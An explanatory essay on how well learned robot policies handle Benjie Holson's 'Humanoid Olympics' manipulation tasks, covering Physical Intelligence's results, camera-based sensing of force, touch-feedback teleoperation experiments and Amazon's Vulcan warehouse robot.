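Holson chose the tasks to expose four weaknesses in robots that learn by copying an operator. The operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and gets no sense of touch. The fourth weakness is precision, which he put at about 1 to 3 centimetres, judging from videos. A robot can handle a towel despite these weaknesses, but a door is harder because the robot has to grip and twist the handle hard, and its hand slips off if it pulls outside the arc in which the door swings.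 In a footnote, he says the imprecision probably comes more from the remote controls than from the learned model. Brooks, who works with Holson, quotes the whole list with approval.

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and guessed that the dress shirt was three to ten years away. In December 2025, three and a half months after the challenge, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that the company's robots had done ten of the fifteen tasks. They also peeled an orange, but broke the rules by using a metal tool, which probably explains why Scientific American counts eleven tasks and Understanding AI counts ten. IHMC Robotics won the bronze medal for doors with a time of 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled up the socks.

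On average, the policies succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks and says it did not try everything that could have raised reliability. For some tasks that Holson meant for a mobile robot, it used one without wheels.

According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. At a 52% success rate, a robot needs about 1.9 attempts per success, so if failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it needs roughly 8 to 19 times as long as a person to complete a task.

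In the second swap test, the company's researchers trained an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without the earlier training on other robot tasks that the company's own model had received. The ordinary model never completed a task, and on average got 9% of the way through one. The earlier training thus enabled the company's own model to do most of the tasks.

The training data provides the other test. The gripper was an awkward shape for turning a sock inside out, but people had already done it with that gripper in the 176 demonstrations, so when the policy fails with a sock, it isn't because the gripper can't do the task.

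### Seeing a push

The robots had no force sensors. Scientific American quotes Holson as saying he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He explains that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows how things bend under pressure. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera picks up the knife bending and the bread squashing, as well as the rubber on the fingertips giving way as the grip tightens.

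In effect, the rubber works like a spring scale:

force = stiffness of the rubber × distance it squashes

If the camera can detect a change of 0.2 millimetres, and squashing the rubber by a millimetre takes 2 newtons, the robot can detect changes in force of about 0.4 newtons, the weight of a 40-gram object. With rubber a quarter as stiff, it could detect changes of about 0.1 newtons, but a key held in the softer fingertips would wobble more. The method also fails when the camera can't see the fingertips, such as when they are inside a sleeve.

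A robot can therefore sometimes do these tasks with cameras instead of force sensors. The company didn't run the same policies with a force sensor, so nobody knows how many of the failures one would have prevented. Its results with Recap suggest that practice could also have prevented some of the failures.

### The tasks left undone

When Holson announced a second set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, no one had yet claimed three of the original fifteen or a stricter version of a fourth.

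| Task | Why it remained |
|---|---|
| Hang a dress shirt | Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve |
| Peel an orange by hand | The gripper could not do it without a tool |
| Push through a self-closing door with a lever | No recorded attempt, though a robot had done the harder pull version |
| Catch a keyring in one hand and use the key with that hand alone | The robot had picked the keys up from a table |

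The shirt and the orange are the clearest evidence that the body limits humanlike robots. Physical Intelligence calls both tasks physically impossible for its robot, so a human operator would have failed too, and more demonstrations would not have helped.

But the gripper lacked the right shape, which is a smaller problem than the one Brooks describes. The company expects to correct the width in its next version. For the orange, the robot used a piece of metal because it needed something hard and sharp enough to get under the peel. The policy then had to balance its forces to avoid damaging the fruit, and it did this using cameras. Neither case shows that a robot needs touch sensing equivalent to 17,000 nerve fibres.

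The door doesn't test the limits of the robot's body, since a robot that can pull such a door open and get through it can presumably push one open too. The keyring is harder to judge. A person positions a key by rolling it between the fingers, and a gripper with two flat fingers has few ways to do that. The robot instead used both grippers to reorient the key, which works but leaves no hand free to hold a bag of shopping.

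Holson's second set, published in January 2026, requires more of the body. It includes hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and putting on a duvet cover, for which a robot may take 46 minutes. He describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer."

Patience doesn't help with the new egg task, in which the robot has to catch an egg tossed from at least three feet (0.9 metres) away. An egg travelling at 3 metres a second covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. To move its hand 20 centimetres and stop in that time, the robot has to accelerate and decelerate it at almost 9 metres per second squared, close to the acceleration of a falling object. The fingers also have to close without crushing the shell. A human operator's attempt would be a poor test of whether a body can do this, because even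 a short delay in the controls could use up most of the time available.

In September 2026, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Figure's trial that month included making beds, which is similar to one of them. The list can't yet show which constraint is responsible, because people may not have seriously tried the unsolved tasks.

### Adding touch and force

The cleanest way to measure the value of touch would be to train the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings. Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close.

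In *The Missing Touch* (2026), people remotely controlled a robot to roll a peg. A device let them feel the pattern of contact at the robot's fingers in one condition and was off in the other. The researchers then trained one copy of π0.5 on each set of demonstrations and tested each copy until it had succeeded 12 times. The copy trained on demonstrations given with touch feedback needed 13 attempts (92% success), while the other needed 19 (63%).

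If the two copies were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. More convincingly, the copy trained with touch feedback was faster, and its movements were much closer to those of people who rolled the peg with their own hands.

The experiment shows that an operator who can feel the object gives better demonstrations, but not how much a robot gains by feeling the object while it works. If most of the benefit comes from better demonstrations, a company could put delicate, expensive sensors on the few robots it uses for training and sell robots without them.

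*DexTeleop-0* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. It describes a system that uses force measurements to adjust an operator's commands to a pair of robot hands, and compares it with versions that adjusted the commands differently or not at all. Novices made 25 attempts at each task with each version, and experienced operators made 10. The benefit depended on the task, the stage of the task and the operator.

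Gentler handling is not always better, because a peg sometimes needs a firm push. When novices inserted a peg using the new system, the thumb pressed with an average of 3.57 newtons, compared with 3.86 under one of the alternatives, but they succeeded less often. There were few attempts, though, so one extra success changes a novice's success rate by four percentage points and an experienced operator's by ten.

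Amazon's Vulcan, which the company presents as its first robot with a sense of touch, is the best example of a robot with force sensing in regular use. It is a fixed arm that puts products into fabric-fronted storage shelves or takes them out, and it adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain report that it handles each item at close to human speed. They think the success rate of warehouse robots like this one, which is over 99%, may be as high as 99.9%. A robot that moves 300 items an hour would fail three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%. Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

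Vulcan shows that force sensors can withstand daily work and that a robot can handle fragile, varied objects at a useful speed. But the arm can reach only a small area and works where people are not allowed, in a building Amazon arranges to suit it. Those conditions may account for much of its success. Amazon could find out how much by running Vulcan on the same shelves with its force readings switched off and comparing how many bags it crushes.
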